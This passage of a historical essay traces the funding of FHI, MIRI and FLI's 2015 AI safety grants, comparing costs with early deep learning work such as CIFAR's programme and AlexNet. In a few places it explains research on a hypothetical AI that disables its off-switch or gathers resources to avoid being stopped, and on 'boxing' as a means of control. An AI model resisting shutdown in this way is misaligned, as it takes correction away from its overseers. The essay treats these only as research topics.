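FHI's technical reports suggest the share was small. *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* lists three reports from 2008: the survey, the policy workshop and the roadmap. The first report directly about controlling AI was Stuart Armstrong's "Utility Indifference" in 2010, a year before FHI hired him as an AI safety researcher.

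Armstrong wanted to stop an AI from resisting its operators. A machine that expects to score 100 points towards its goal if it stays on, but only 20 if someone switches it off, has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers add 80 points for being switched off, the machine expects 100 either way and gains nothing by disabling the switch. The idea turned out to be hard to apply safely, but developing it needed only a mathematician's time.

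The books and papers support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky, who was not at FHI, wrote the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Oxford also submitted a case study of FHI's work, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. The research it cites includes the *Nature* paper, *Global Catastrophic Risks* and a paper on how survivors underestimate past dangers, all of which are about risk in general.

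Working time gives a rough estimate of how much FHI spent on AI. From 2006 to 2010, Bostrom and the fellows supplied about 17 person-years. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI soon grew into a separate project. If that took half his time for two years, and he and Sandberg together spent another six months on AI over the rest of the period, AI took one and a half person-years, or 9 per cent of the total. Another year for the brain emulation roadmap would raise the share to 15 per cent. At £70,000 per person-year, FHI spent perhaps £105,000 on AI in five years, or £175,000 including brain emulation.

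In November 2006 Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias with FHI's support. Bostrom, Sandberg, Shulman and Yudkowsky were among its contributors, and Yudkowsky published many of his Sequences there before he moved to LessWrong, which FHI also sponsored. Overcoming Bias may have been FHI's cheapest contribution, since it cost almost nothing to run, and it brought the risks of AI to far more readers than FHI's journal articles did.

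## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 to 2015, with an insurer and private donors

By early 2014 FHI had a budget of about £700,000 a year (about $1.1 million), about 50% more than in 2008–2009. Most of it came from two projects, one on future technology for the Martin School and one on insurance models for the insurer Amlin. In the same years FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*.

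### Checking the 60/20/20 split

Sandberg gives a total for each main funder. His percentages cover 2005 to 2016, so the table includes the Martin School's first grant.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant | 2006–2012 | £1,300,000 |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1,200,000 |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £900,000 |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
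| Total | | £4,160,000 |

Sandberg attributes 60 per cent of the funding to the Martin School, 20 per cent to Amlin and 20 per cent to private donors, and the sums he gives roughly match these shares. The main uncertainty is whether the £760,000 includes £225,000 that a private donor gave to the future technology programme. Sandberg mentions that gift separately and does not say whether it is included.

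| Treatment of the £225,000 | Martin School | Amlin | Private donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the £760,000 | 60.1% | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Added to the £760,000 | 57.0% | 20.5% | 22.5% |
| Added to the Martin School's money | 62.1% | 20.5% | 17.3% |

All three versions round to 60, 20 and 20 to the nearest ten, but the first is the closest overall. The £225,000 is therefore probably part of the £760,000, though the evidence is weak.

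Besides ENHANCE, the split leaves out a Leverhulme Trust grant for work on population ethics, and two awards from 2015: $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute and €2 million from the European Research Council (ERC). The two awards totalled about £2.7 million, equal to nearly two-thirds of the first table's total. FHI spent most of that money after 2015, which may be why Sandberg did not count it.

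### A yearly average

The best account of FHI's finances in this period is Nick Beckstead's interview with its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the notes of which appear in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers that he might have gone easy on it, but most of his questions were factual.

Ó hÉigeartaigh said that two large projects supplied more than 80 per cent of the £700,000. One would end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. The first must be the future technology programme and the second the Amlin project. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, the programme started in September 2011, so its £1.2 million probably covered four years, a little longer than Sandberg's dates suggest. That is £300,000 a year. Amlin's £900,000 over three years adds another £300,000 a year, which brings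 the total to £600,000, or 86 per cent of the budget, and fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's figure. If FHI had spent the programme's money in three years, the two projects would have supplied the whole £700,000, and none of it could have come from the private gifts he also mentioned.

The next table spreads each sum evenly over its months.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant | £186,000 | £186,000 | – | – | – |
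| Future technology programme | £100,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
| Amlin | – | – | £200,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Total | £286,000 | £486,000 | £500,000 | £600,000 | £500,000 |

These sources averaged £474,000 a year. Private gifts probably added between £225,000 and £800,000 over the five years. The lower figure counts only the gift to the future technology programme. The upper figure adds the £760,000, less the £185,000 that individuals gave in 2008–2009, and assumes that the £760,000 excluded the programme gift and that the remainder arrived after 2010. With these gifts, the average was £520,000 to £635,000 a year, or roughly $0.8 million to $1 million. The Singularity Institute and MIRI spent an average of $1.1 million a year over the same period, including the last two Summits.

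The average leaves out the Leverhulme grant and any smaller academic grants, and it doesn't show how much FHI's income changed from year to year. In 2017, Open Philanthropy called FHI's academic grants "lumpy and hard to predict". By then, FHI's revenue and spending had reached about £1 million a year.

FHI also had very little in reserve. In April 2014 it held about £100,000 that it could spend freely, enough for seven weeks at that year's rate of spending. MIRI had started the year with enough for about two and a half years. FHI's managers couldn't build up savings from project grants, and they had recently used some of the reserves to pay two researchers who were between grants.

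### The future technology programme

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology was formally separate from FHI, but Bostrom directed it from the same offices and Ó hÉigeartaigh managed both. A 2011 notice on LessWrong, *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, called it "roughly a spin-off of FHI" that would focus on AI, nanotechnology and "differential technological development", the idea that people should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

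The School's own brief was wider, covering the analysis of long-range technological change and of how future technologies might affect society. This was close to what FHI already wanted to study, and it clearly included AI.

One result had little to do with existential risk. Carl Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg says the figure was widely cited and widely misunderstood. It was an estimate of the share of jobs that computers might become able to do, not a forecast of unemployment. The Martin School later built two more programmes on this work.

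The programme's most important contribution was paying Bostrom's salary. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the project ending in August 2015 covered it, along with FHI's "core processes", which included visitors, conferences and outreach. The Martin School therefore paid for much of the writing of *Superintelligence*.

### The private donors

Only one large donor from these years is named in a reliable source. Beckstead records "one large philanthropic donation" from Alexander Tamas, a technology investor, for Daniel Dewey's AI safety fellowship. It was to last until the summer of 2015. FHI also named an AI safety initiative after Tamas.

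Tamas may well have given the £225,000, though no source names its donor or gives the size of his gift. The programme paid for AI research, and £225,000 would have covered about three years of a researcher's time, roughly the length of Dewey's post.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Thanks* (2014) is a one-line note thanking a company, Investling Group, for "their recent financial contribution", without giving the amount. The remaining donors were mostly individuals who gave small sums. FHI spent little time seeking such gifts, although it could use them more freely than its other money. In September 2014 Dewey tried to raise more with an appeal on LessWrong, *The Future of Humanity Institute Could Make Use of Your Money*. He wrote that many people misunderstood FHI's finances, and that belonging to an ancient university did not guarantee funding or stability.

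Tamas wanted AI safety research, and his gift let Dewey do it. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Dewey and Bostrom could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. The other researchers had a good deal of freedom too, but their institutional funders placed "fairly substantial constraints" on them.

### Insurance models

Amlin insured other insurers against very large losses, such as those from hurricanes. Companies in this business use computer models to estimate how much a rare disaster would cost them, and most buy the models from the same few suppliers.

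Suppose a model estimates that a severe storm would cost each of ten insurers £1 billion, when it would really cost each of them £2 billion. If only one insurer relies on the model, that insurer may fail, but the other nine can still pay their customers. If all ten rely on it, the same storm leaves them all short of money. This is a systemic risk, meaning one that threatens the whole market. The Future of Humanity Institute compared it to a house of cards and noted that such risks had played a part in the financial crisis. MS Amlin, as the company is now called, says the crisis prompted it to commission the research.

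FHI announced the project on 30 May 2013 in the Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk*. Sandberg believes it was the first collaboration between Oxford's philosophy department and industry. The researchers studied the models and the people who used them, including the biases that lead underwriters to trust a model too much.

The main product was a Future of Humanity Institute white paper, which the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015) dates to 4 November 2015. Thirty volunteers from universities, insurers, brokers, regulators and the companies that sell the models contributed to it, and they designed a scorecard that a firm could use to check its own practices. They explained in the paper that the score served more to indicate whether those practices would help reduce risk than to measure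 the risk exactly.

The subject was partly familiar to FHI, because "Probing the Improbable" had already dealt with faulty estimates of risk, and an insurer with a faulty model has much the same problem. But an insurance market can collapse without threatening humanity's survival. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to another institute at Oxford.

The Amlin project took up more than two-fifths of FHI's budget in its full years, and it benefited the institute's other work mostly indirectly. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that a researcher cost about £55,000 a year in salary, pension, rent and other essentials, or about £77,000 with travel, events and a share of management and administration included. If Amlin paid at the higher rate, up to £86,000 of its £300,000 a year went to these additional costs, some of which helped the whole institute. The money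 was also new to the field, since an insurer was very unlikely to have given it to MIRI.

The Amlin contract also came at a useful time. In November 2012, Maxwell (2012) reported in *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI was paying Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong from unassigned funds until it could find grants for them. Six months later, FHI had the contract. The project served FHI's own aims mainly by keeping the institute going.

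### The turn to AI

FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, from 14 to 17 January 2011. Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* there, and Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk. DeepMind was only a few months old and had little to show, but it would soon be one of the leading laboratories in deep learning. FHI therefore had personal contact with people in that field almost two years before the ImageNet result of 2012.

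In December 2012 Oxford hosted that year's main conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. FHI followed it with its own two-day meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the keynote. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had joined because of the future technology programme, was responsible for much of the success of these meetings.

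FHI also began hiring people specifically to work on AI. Armstrong, a mathematician who had already written "Utility Indifference" for FHI, joined in September 2011 as its first technical AI safety researcher. Dewey followed in 2012. Armstrong's early subjects included "boxing", or confining an AI so that it can only answer questions. This is close to the "tool" AI that Karnofsky recommended to the Singularity Institute. Some of that institute's people had joined the discussions in Oxford that led to Armstrong's paper.

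In *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, Bostrom argued that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still have almost any goal, including one that people would find worthless. Most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Its designers would therefore need to give it a safe goal, or find a reliable way to limit it, before it became too powerful to correct. Bostrom considered several routes to such a machine, including brain emulation and machine learning, and most of the argument does not depend on which one succeeds.

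Writing the book required time to think and very little equipment. If Bostrom spent 50% to 80% of his time on it from the start of 2011 to the middle of 2014, it took 1.75 to 2.8 person-years. At £77,000 a year, that comes to between £135,000 and £215,000. The true cost was higher, because a professor costs an employer much more than an ordinary researcher, but it was probably comparable to one year of Amlin's funding.

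### Staff, and how much of their time went to AI

The counts below come from different times of year and do not all measure the same thing. The third column estimates the average number of researchers over the year. The 2015 estimate uses only arrival and departure dates.

| Year | Known count | Researchers, estimated average | New research fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4 or 5 staff early in the year | 4 | Armstrong |
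| 2012 | 7 full-time researchers in November | 6 | Dewey |
| 2013 | 13 staff in December | 8 | Frey, Müller, Beckstead |
| 2014 | 12 staff in April, 9 of them researchers | 9 | – |
| 2015 | – | 10 | Owain Evans, Ben Levinstein, Feng Zhou, Simon Beard |

The 2014 count of nine researchers fits the budget well, since at £77,000 each they would have cost £693,000. Over the five years, FHI had about 37 person-years of research.

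No record shows how the researchers divided their time, so the shares in the next table are guesses based on their posts and publications. Armstrong, for example, also wrote about how quickly a civilisation could spread between galaxies.

| Researcher | Time at FHI, 2011–2015 | Share on AI | Person-years on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 5 years | 50–80% | 2.5–4.0 |
| Armstrong | 4 years 4 months | 60–90% | 2.6–3.9 |
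| Dewey | About 3 years | 80–100% | 2.4–3.0 |
| Müller | Up to 3 years | 20–50% | 0.6–1.5 |
| Evans | Up to 1 year | 50–100% | 0.5–1.0 |
| Sandberg | 5 years | 10–20% | 0.5–1.0 |
| Total | | | 9.1–14.4 |

AI therefore took between a quarter and two-fifths of FHI's research time, compared with about a tenth in 2006 to 2010. At £77,000 per person-year, FHI spent roughly £700,000 to £1.1 million on AI. Beckstead also credits Ó hÉigeartaigh and Carl Shulman with work on AI risk, but the table leaves them out because Ó hÉigeartaigh was mainly a manager and Shulman was a research associate.

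Technical safety research was only part of this. Armstrong, Dewey and Evans supplied between five and a half and eight person-years, worth about £420,000 to £610,000. Evans's work was the closest to machine learning. His 2015 paper, "Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents", examined how a program could infer what people want from what they do, when people have limited time and knowledge. Someone who always takes the slow road home may like the view, or may not know about the fast road. A program that ignores the second possibility will infer a preference for the slow road even when the person doesn't know about the fast one. Even this work used small mathematical models of behaviour, not large neural networks.

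### Would more money have helped?

FHI could have hired more people with more money. In late 2012 it advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted, but could pay only one. Hiring the other three at £77,000 each would have cost £231,000 a year. FHI hired one of the three a year later, and another went to a different project that FHI thought valuable. Beckstead suspected he was one of the applicants FHI could not afford. FHI also had two very good candidates for a project manager's job and could hire only one.

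Unlike FHI, MIRI in 2014 had money but few people ready to do its research. Oxford's name probably explains much of the difference. FHI got far more good applications than it had places, and most of its work was open to philosophers and other academics with no training in MIRI's kind of mathematics. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought finding good people would become harder only if FHI suddenly received something like £2 million. Even then, he expected a more systematic search to solve the problem.

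Armstrong, like Bostrom in 2011, expected unrestricted money to lead to more work on AI. He said in the discussion under Maxwell's post that FHI would use the money to hire people, lengthen contracts and free researchers from the terms of their grants. The post lists machine intelligence first among the areas where FHI wanted to expand, ahead of synthetic biology and surveillance.

In 2014 Beckstead asked what FHI would do with about £60,000, £600,000 or £3 million. None of the plans included a machine learning researcher or engineer, although £3 million would have paid for a much larger AI team. With £60,000, FHI would have funded essay prizes and journalists' visits and added to its reserves. With £600,000, it would have hired more support staff, secured Bostrom's salary, and recruited experts in synthetic biology and the history of science. With £3 million, it might have studied particular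 dangers such as nuclear war in depth, or set up a joint programme with the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, though funders had recently turned down a similar proposal.

### The European Research Council grant

When the future technology programme ended in August 2015, FHI needed a new source for Bostrom's salary. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds university research for the EU, had by then chosen him for an Advanced Grant. Its *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results* (2015), dated 3 June, lists him among those selected from the 2014 call for proposals. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced the award on 25 August, and FHI announced it a week later.

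FHI could spend the grant from 1 October 2015. Opendata, web and dolomites' *Uncertainty and Precaution*, a page on a website that republishes EU research data, gives this start date and a total of €2,066,976 over five years. Spread evenly, that is about €103,000, or £75,000, for the last three months of 2015, so the grant hardly affects FHI's budget for this period. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* covers work up to March 2021, so the project ran at least six months longer than planned.

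The ERC paid for research on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from a possibly disastrous technology until they understand it better. Bostrom pointed out that the research needed to understand a danger can itself be dangerous. An experiment in altering the climate, for example, might cause the harm it was meant to assess. According to CORDIS, his team was to develop a better rule and test it on three cases: altering the climate, biotechnology that could be used as a weapon, and automation and machine intelligence. The grant gave FHI five years of financial security, but again only part of the work it funded was on AI.

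## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

FHI's other large award of 2015 was entirely for AI, unlike its European grant. It came from FLI, a volunteer-run charity in the Boston area that had held the first formal grant competition in AI safety. University computer scientists could apply on the same terms as MIRI and FHI, so the results give some idea of who wanted to study learning systems once there was money for it.

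### From a conference to a call for proposals

In January 2015 FLI brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks on the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders and a long-standing donor to MIRI, paid for the whole event. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts conferences at 5 per cent of the year's $2.9 million in spending, so the meeting cost at most about $145,000.

After the conference, FLI published a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work on keeping AI safe and useful. More than 8,600 people eventually signed the letter, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. MIRI had spent years without endorsements of that kind. After the letter came out, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading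 AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's money for a first round of grants. According to its *Grants Timeline* (2015), FLI issued the call on 22 January, took short proposals until 1 March and invited some applicants to send full ones by 17 May. It announced the awards on 1 July and planned to pay them on 1 September, just over seven months after the call.

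The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its grant competition to academics, staff of other nonprofits and independent researchers, according to its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015). They could spend the money on salaries for students and postdocs, among other things. FLI listed machine learning among the eligible fields, but it would not pay for research meant only to make AI more capable. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, reported that FLI expected most projects to cost between $100,000 and $500,000.

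### How the reviewers chose

About 300 applicants asked for $105 million, or $350,000 each on average. Sixteen reviewers chose 37 projects, so about 12 per cent of applicants received grants, which totalled about 6 per cent of the money requested.

Musk's money came with the condition that FLI spend $2 million of it in each of three years, which made short projects hard to fund. If FLI had chosen one-year projects costing $1 million in total, it would have had only $1 million left for the first year of all the longer projects. If those cost the same every year, FLI could have awarded only $4 million of the $6 million.

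Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the grants. When it decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 projects were below the line for funding. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the organization did not want good applicants to be discouraged from working on AI safety. An Open Philanthropy staff member also reworked about ten budgets to fit the three-year schedule.

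The machine learning researcher Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round. Ten advanced to the second round and four won grants, so his support may have accounted for a tenth of the winners.

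FLI also kept the grants small. It told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and three of the winners asked for between $98,400 and $99,750. It limited overheads to 15 per cent, while US universities often charge federal grants more than 50 per cent of direct costs. If FLI's limit also applied to direct costs, a $250,000 award left about $217,000 for research. A 55 per cent rate would have left about $161,000. Some professors did not know whether they had to negotiate the lower rate with their universities.

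The awards listed in FLI's annual report add up to $6,704,830. They ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million, with a median of $125,000. FLI gave the total as $7.1 million in that report and as $6.5 million on its later web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The higher figure is close to the $7,186,000 that Musk and Open Philanthropy had made available, so it may be the size of the fund rather than the total awarded.

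### What MIRI received

MIRI won $250,000 over three years for its technical agenda, along with $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) says the main award would pay for workshops and "a few person-years" of research, and *July 2015 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2015) says there would be three workshops. At MIRI's full cost of about $400,000 per person-year, the award would have paid for less than eight months of one person's work, so MIRI must have counted little more than salaries and relied on other donors for the rest.

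The main award came to about $83,000 a year, or 9 per cent of what MIRI had spent in 2014. In 2015 alone, MIRI counted about $170,000 from FLI, which was roughly two-thirds of the award and 17 per cent of MIRI's average yearly income over the previous five years. MIRI probably recorded two years' money in 2015, because it lists FLI's total giving by November 2021 as $250,252, which leaves about one more year's share.

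The Puerto Rico conference may have mattered more to MIRI than the grant. Soon afterwards, MIRI's leaders concluded that the field would have more money and began preparing to grow. MIRI said in its July announcement that payments for the Singularity Summit had recently ended. Singularity University had evidently paid in instalments, which makes it more likely that MIRI's $365,806 gain in 2013 was one of these payments.

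FLI gave AI Impacts a very small grant of $49,310. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this money and another $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

### What FHI received

The largest award by far was $1.5 million for a strategic research centre that FHI would run jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its staff were to develop policies that governments and companies could adopt before AI exceeded human abilities. Owain Evans of FHI won $227,212 for research on learning human preferences.

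Sandberg gives the total for FHI researchers as $1.8 million. The grants for the centre and Evans's project add up to $1,727,212, so he probably also counted the $119,670 that Owen Cotton-Barratt won through the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that worked closely with FHI.

Spread over three years, $1.8 million is $600,000 a year, about 55 per cent of FHI's 2014 budget of $1.1 million. But Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the centre's award as £1 million for both universities. If they shared it equally, FHI's part of the $1.8 million was about $1.1 million, which would cover a third of its usual budget each year for three years. FHI spent little of the money in 2015, since the centre opened in 2016.

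Oxford University also mentioned that FHI was hiring computer scientists and machine learning researchers. In April 2014, even FHI's plans for an extra £3 million had included neither. FHI now had more money, but deep learning had also advanced for another year, so it's hard to tell which led to the hiring.

### The projects by method

The table sorts the 37 projects by the main method in their summaries.

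| Main method | Projects | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 9 | $1,497,920 | 22% |
| Formal theory and verification | 8 | $1,112,513 | 17% |
| Planning, robotics, simulation and other AI | 8 | $1,421,400 | 21% |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | 8 | $2,224,190 | 33% |
| Conferences and teaching | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

The nine machine learning projects together received slightly less than the Oxford-Cambridge centre. Some of the boundaries between categories are debatable, because five projects in other rows, on moral judgement, incentives among AI systems, self-modifying programs, planning and human oversight, also dealt partly with learning. Including them would raise the count to 14 projects and the share to 35 per cent.

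Deep learning received much less. The two projects that centred on it received $141,642 in total, or 2 per cent of the money. Fuxin Li's project at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied errors in image recognition. Kaj Sotala's, which received the smallest grant of the round, tried to teach deep networks moral concepts. Including Seth Herd's neural network model of how the brain chooses goals would raise the share to just under 4 per cent.

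MIRI's project was in formal theory and continued the institute's work on corrigibility, cooperation, and AI systems that reason about a world they are part of. FLI also gave Ramana Kumar at Cambridge $36,750 to work with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein on programs that reason about their own successors.

In the same round, the Future of Life Institute granted $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink, a critic of this approach at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. He argued that proofs about self-improving machines depend on unrealistic assumptions and run into Löb's theorem, the obstacle Fallenstein and Kumar were trying to get around. He proposed letting a system change itself in small, reversible steps and testing each change against experience. Unlike MIRI's plan, which needed mathematicians, his needed a working system to test.

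### Three university projects on learning systems

Three of the machine learning projects illustrate what the money could buy. The last column assumes that the whole award paid for graduate students, at $70,000 a year each.

| Project leader | Award | Average per year over three years | Most student-years it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | $114,000 | 4.9 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | $85,000 | 3.6 |
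| Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | $121,642 | $41,000 | 1.7 |

Russell wanted AI systems to infer what people value from what they do, while allowing for the limits on what people can do. For example, a machine shouldn't infer from the lack of a cure for cancer that people don't mind having it. He also planned to study how a system should decide when to stop thinking and act. In 2016 he and three Berkeley colleagues published "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which acknowledges FLI's support. They treated a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both succeed by satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might exaggerate the steps that matter, and a robot that expects to be taught can learn more from this. The experiments used small navigation problems and no deep networks.

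The grant helped to start a centre at Berkeley led by Russell. Open Philanthropy later gave the university $5,555,550 over five years for the centre, sixteen times as much as FLI had awarded him.

Liang's subject was closer to the systems that companies were beginning to use. A self-driving car might pass every test in ordinary traffic and then fail in a natural disaster without detecting that anything had changed. He wanted learning systems to recognise when their assumptions no longer held. He and his student Pang Wei Koh credited an FLI award in one paper, "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" (2017). They estimated how removing a single training example would change a model's prediction, without retraining the model for each one. An engineer can use this to find the examples behind a mistake. The paper included tests on deep networks and won a best paper award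 at a leading machine learning conference.

Li studied deep networks directly. Researchers had recently found that a change to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify it. Li proposed to estimate how far a new image was from those the network could handle, so that a robot could stop before acting on a bad guess. In 2017 he and Xin Li published a way to detect such altered images from the activity inside the network. This useful work on deep learning had a smaller budget than MIRI's legal fees for a year.

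These projects were relatively well funded. Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. Because of the limits on FLI's money, each multi-year grant was legally a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for professors to plan and hire. Even so, grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers by April 2017, slightly more than one per project. Many grantees had other funding too, so the papers cannot be credited entirely to FLI's grants.

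### Who wanted to work on learning systems?

Seven of the nine machine learning projects came from university departments other than FHI's. Evans's was the only one from FHI. Jessica Taylor of MIRI helped with it, but MIRI led none of the nine. MIRI could have proposed a machine learning project under the call, but instead asked for money to continue its existing research. This is further evidence that MIRI stayed out of machine learning by choice, though it might also have doubted that reviewers would fund such a project from an institute with no record in the field.

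The median machine learning grant was $134,247, only about $9,000 more than the median for the round. MIRI's reserves at the end of 2014 could have paid for all nine machine learning projects, while the £100,000 FHI could spend freely in April 2014 would have covered only one typical project. The grants were small partly because universities already paid for the professors, offices and much of the equipment. MIRI would have had to pay for all of these itself, and persuade someone like Liang to leave Stanford or supervise its staff from there.

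The round has serious weaknesses as a test of what researchers wanted to do. FLI did not publish the rejected proposals, so the figures leave out nearly nine in ten applicants. Researchers also chose whether to apply, and a deep learning researcher with plenty of money from Google had little reason to write two proposals for $100,000. Open Philanthropy thought that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn between the two stages, but it did not get to ask them why. It also thought that pressure to keep budgets small might partly explain the shortage of deep learning. It later became more worried that some researchers would describe work they already planned as AI safety.

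The reviewers had preferences and connections too. Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, helped run the competition in which FHI won the largest award. Open Philanthropy attended the final meeting and thought the panel had favoured neither academics nor the existing AI safety groups. But Open Philanthropy was funding some of the grants, and its staff had friends and former colleagues among the applicants.

The biggest problem is timing, because by 2015 deep learning was already prominent and worry about AI had become respectable. In 2008 a similar call would have reached far fewer neural network researchers, and most of them would have had little reason to think their systems might become dangerous.

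## What similar sums bought in machine learning before 2016

The Singularity Institute and MIRI together spent about $4.6 million from 2010 to 2014. Geoffrey Hinton's research programme in Canada probably had about $4.9 million in the same period. His group at Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest with graphics cards worth little more than $1,000. A budget the size of MIRI's could contribute to important work in machine learning, but these figures leave out much that universities, students and investors paid for.

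### Hinton's Canadian programme

In 2004, when most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to back them. CIFAR is a mostly publicly funded nonprofit that brings together academics from different universities. According to CIFAR (2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed the programme, which they called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About 15 people, including biologists and engineers, made their case at a hotel in Vancouver to Mel Silverman, who advised the institute on which programmes to approve.

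CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years. If those were Canadian dollars, as seems likely, that was about US$920,000 a year, close to what MIRI spent in 2014. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, named after the programme's present title, lists renewals in 2008 and 2014. The researchers had four years before the first renewal and six more before the second, while the Singularity Institute often could not be sure of the next year's income.

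The money mostly paid for meetings, research support and time away from other duties. Members kept their university posts, so it did not have to cover anyone's full salary. Hinton had first come to Canada in 1987, partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. CIFAR quotes him as saying that the fellowship let him pursue his research alongside his teaching at Toronto.

C$1 million a year divided among 15 people is about C$67,000 each. If a professor cost a university C$150,000 a year in salary and benefits, all 15 cost C$2.25 million a year, more than twice CIFAR's contribution. Other grants paid for many of their students, and the universities supplied the offices and laboratories. An independent institute would have needed at least three times CIFAR's contribution to support the same group.

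An early result of the programme was "A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets", which Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published in 2006. Networks with many layers had been hard to train, partly because the error signal often became too weak to guide the layers furthest from the output. Hinton and his co-authors trained one layer at a time. The first layer learned common patterns in the data, the next learned patterns among the first layer's outputs, and so on. They then adjusted the whole network together. Researchers later found simpler ways to train deep networks, but this paper did a lot to revive interest in them.

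In 2009 two of Hinton's graduate students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, worked with him on a deep network for recognising speech sounds. It beat the best published results on a standard test. In 2011 Karnofsky proposed speech recognition research to the Singularity Institute, and the students' success suggests that a small group could have done useful work on it. Companies such as Microsoft and Google were needed to turn the method into products.

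CIFAR has an interest in taking credit for deep learning, but Yann LeCun in New York and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland also made early progress on neural networks with other funders' money. LeCun was a longtime member of CIFAR's programme, so his results are hard to assign to one source. CIFAR's great advantage was that it could support people who already had decades of experience. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, and a recent graduate hired in 2004 would not have had that experience.

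### Two graphics cards

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton described the winning network in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012). They trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards normally bought for video games. Graphics cards suit neural networks because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia launched the GTX 580 in late 2010 at $499. The version they used had twice the memory and cost somewhat more, so the pair probably cost between $1,000 and $1,200, about three days of Eliezer Yudkowsky's salary in 2014.

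The network had 60 million weights and was too big for one card's three gigabytes of memory, so the researchers put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Training on 1.2 million photographs took five to six days. In the contest, a program could make five guesses about the main object in a photograph. All five were wrong in 15.3 per cent of cases, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

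Each training run took five or six days, so in a year the group could have used the same cards to train the full network 60 to 70 times, trying a new design each time. It could also have tested many smaller networks. Repeated runs mattered because the researchers had to find out by trial and error which designs worked.

Labour cost much more than the equipment. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were graduate students, and Krizhevsky wrote the software that made the cards fast enough. At $70,000 a year, the figure used earlier for American universities, one student would have cost as much as 60 or 70 pairs of cards. Canadian students cost less, but their time was still the larger expense. The work also depended on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and then Stanford, had spent years building with her colleagues. Tens of thousands of online workers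 had labelled the pictures for small payments.

In March 2013 Google bought a company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up shortly after the contest. The company had no product, so Google was paying for the three researchers' skill. Cade Metz, a technology reporter, gives the price as $44 million in his book *Genius Makers* (2021). By then a safety group could still afford the cards, but it had little chance of hiring these researchers.

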